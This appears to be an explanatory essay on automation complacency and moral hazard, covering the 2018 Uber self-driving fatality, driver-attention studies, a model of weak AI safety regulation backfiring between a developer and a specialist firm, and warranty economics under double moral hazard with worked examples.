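Morris and colleagues' main example is a death in Tempe, Arizona. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman crossing the road. A safety operator sat in the car to take control if the software ran into difficulty, but according to the paper, the operator spent 36% of the drive watching a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also faulted Uber for failing to address "automation complacency", which means paying too little attention to a machine because it seems reliable.

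Morris and colleagues prefer to call this moral hazard. They think the NTSB's explanation implies that the operator cared more about entertainment than about human lives. In their view, she had rarely needed to intervene, so she came to trust the car and felt "insured against loss".

The two explanations are closer than Morris and colleagues suggest. By their own definition, complacency also comes from trust in a machine that has worked well, and it does not imply indifference to human life. An economist would instead ask who bore the loss. The pedestrian was in far more danger than the operator, which fits the usual meaning of moral hazard, but Morris and colleagues do not base their argument on this.

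The remedy depends on why operators stop paying attention. If they look away because someone else would bear the harm, penalties should make them more attentive. If their attention fades because nothing happens for hours, penalties may do little, and the company has to change the job, for example by shortening shifts or monitoring operators' eyes.

Studies of ordinary drivers suggest that attention fades even when people risk their own safety. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 volunteers who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot, a partial automation system, for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention. As they learned how the warnings worked, they more often looked away or did other things just before and after a warning. A 2020 study by the same institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found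 that drivers of a Volvo with automatic lane centering were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Both studies were small, and neither measured how many crashes the inattention caused.

Being less careful with a safer machine can be reasonable. Suppose an accident costs a warehouse 500, and a supervisor who costs 10 a year prevents four out of five accidents. If the forklifts alone would have a 10% chance of an accident each year, the supervisor reduces expected accident losses by 40 a year. If better engineering lowers that chance to 2%, the supervisor reduces them by only 8, so the warehouse will stop paying for one. The accident rate is then 2%, the same as with the worse forklifts and a supervisor, but the expected yearly cost of accidents and supervision falls from 20 to 10.

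This becomes a problem if an accident also costs an injured worker 500 that nobody reimburses. The supervisor is then worth 16 a year to the warehouse and the worker together, but the warehouse still has no reason to pay 10.

Users can also trust the check too much. Suppose half of all fleets have a 2% chance of an accident and half have a 10% chance, and they pass a test at the usual rates of 95% and 20%. Fleets that pass have an average accident risk of about 3.4%, so a supervisor still saves about 13.6 and is worth keeping. A warehouse that treated the pass as proof of a 2% risk would dismiss the supervisor. If its fleet actually had a 10% risk, its yearly cost would rise from 20 to 50.

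Morris and colleagues suggest several ways to limit such reliance, but don't claim that all of them are practical. Designers could make a car less cautious or have it occasionally do something unexpected but safe, so that other drivers assume less about it. Warning signs might help, although people tend to ignore signs they see often. For operators, they cite the idea of designing automation that gives a realistic impression of its reliability and keeps the operator engaged. A warehouse could also stage harmless faults at random and record whether its supervisors notice, to measure their attention before an accident happens.

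### Safety rules for only one of two firms

A rule that requires one firm to meet a standard can give its partner a reason to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it for customers. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can then add more. Each firm's cost is the square of what it contributes, so each improvement costs more than the last. In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and the firms agree on how to divide the revenue before they start work.

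With no regulation and an equal division, each firm contributes 0.25. The final level of safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 the firms had chosen themselves. The developer can then contribute nothing, because the specialist would rather do all the work than leave the market. Safety falls to 0.49. If the firms still divide revenue equally, the developer earns 0.245 and the specialist barely breaks even. In Laufer and colleagues' own version, the firms also renegotiate the split. The developer ends up with 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245, but safety is still only 0.49.

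The fall in safety can be larger. If the firms divide the revenue equally, Laufer and colleagues' formulas imply that any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the developer stop contributing, so a standard of 0.38 would lower safety from 0.5 to 0.38. They prove that some weak standard lowers safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A standard at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety.

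Laufer and colleagues also find that regulating both firms can help everyone. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. The firms could not have achieved this by agreement, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by adding less than it had promised. Regulation makes the promises binding, and the researchers suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for it. They found both effects again in simulations where firms could also invest in performance.

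In Tsoy's model of AI providers and their clients, described earlier, a standard for finished products never caused the provider to do less. The results probably differ because of when the parties bargain. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, so if it cuts its investment, clients that face higher costs will pay it less. Laufer and colleagues' developer secures its share before investing, so it can cut its investment without losing any of that share. A regulator would therefore need to know how firms in the industry set their prices to predict which effect a weak standard would have.

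Neither model uses data on real firms, and both assume perfect enforcement. But the mechanism does not depend on AI. If a regulator held warehouses to a lenient accident standard and required nothing of forklift suppliers, a supplier could leave out a sensor and rely on its customers to put up barriers instead.

### When both supplier and user can prevent accidents

In 1985 the economists Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross used a similar problem, which they called double moral hazard, to explain why product warranties cover only part of a loss. A forklift accident may depend on both the supplier's engineering and how the warehouse loads and maintains the machine. The warehouse has no reason to take care if the warranty covers the full loss, and the supplier has no reason to do so if there is no warranty.

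Suppose each unit of care by either party lowers the expected loss by *L*, and that *e* units of care cost the party that takes them ½*e*². If a warranty covers a share *w* of the loss, the supplier takes *wL* units of care and the user takes (1 − *w*)*L*. After subtracting the cost of care, their joint gain is

*L*² − ½*L*² × [*w*² + (1 − *w*)²]

This is largest when *w* is one half. If a test can verify the supplier's care, the contract can require *L* units directly. The warranty is then unnecessary, and the user can bear the whole loss and take *L* units of care too. With *L* at 10, the options are:

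| Arrangement | Supplier's care | User's care | Joint gain | In terms of *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warranty or full warranty, no test | 0 or 10 | 10 or 0 | 50 | 0.5*L*² |
| Warranty for half the loss, no test | 5 | 5 | 75 | 0.75*L*² |
| Test of the supplier's care, no warranty | 10 | 10 | 100 | *L*² |

Without a test, the two parties take a total of 10 units of care, whatever the warranty covers. A half warranty therefore prevents no more accidents than a full one, but it lowers the total cost of care because each party's first units cost less than its last. Laufer and colleagues' example has the same structure. Without regulation, safety was 0.5 however the firms divided the revenue. With an equal division and no regulation, the firms jointly earned three quarters of what they earned with standards for both.

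The test is worth up to 25 in this example, but that figure leaves out people outside the contract. Suppose each unit of care also saves bystanders 10. The warehouse and the supplier would still agree on 10 units each, for a total gain of 300 including the bystanders. With 20 units each, the gain would be 400. Liability for bystanders' injuries could close this gap, but a perfect test cannot, because neither party wants more care than it already gets.

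The calculation also assumes that the warehouse judges the risk correctly. If the warehouse relaxes because the fleet passed the test and takes only 5 units of care, the joint gain is 87.5, which is still better than a half warranty without a test. If it takes no care, the gain falls to 50. The test remains the better option as long as the warehouse takes at least about 30% of the care it should.

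A test that misses part of the supplier's care is more dangerous because, as in the earlier warranty example, a warehouse that drops the warranty after a pass leaves the supplier no reason to take care over updates. Suppose the supplier has two tasks, engineering the forklifts and testing later updates. Each unit of care in either task again lowers the expected loss by 10, and each task has its own cost of ½*e*². The test can verify only the engineering:

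| Arrangement | Joint gain |
|---|---|
| No test, warranty for two thirds of the loss | 116.7 |
| Test of the engineering, no warranty | 100 |
| Test of the engineering, warranty for half the loss | 125 |

If the two sides use the test and drop the warranty, they are worse off than if they had never used the test. They gain from the test only if they reduce the warranty without abolishing it. The remaining warranty has to cover accidents caused by bad updates, because the test could not help to prevent those.
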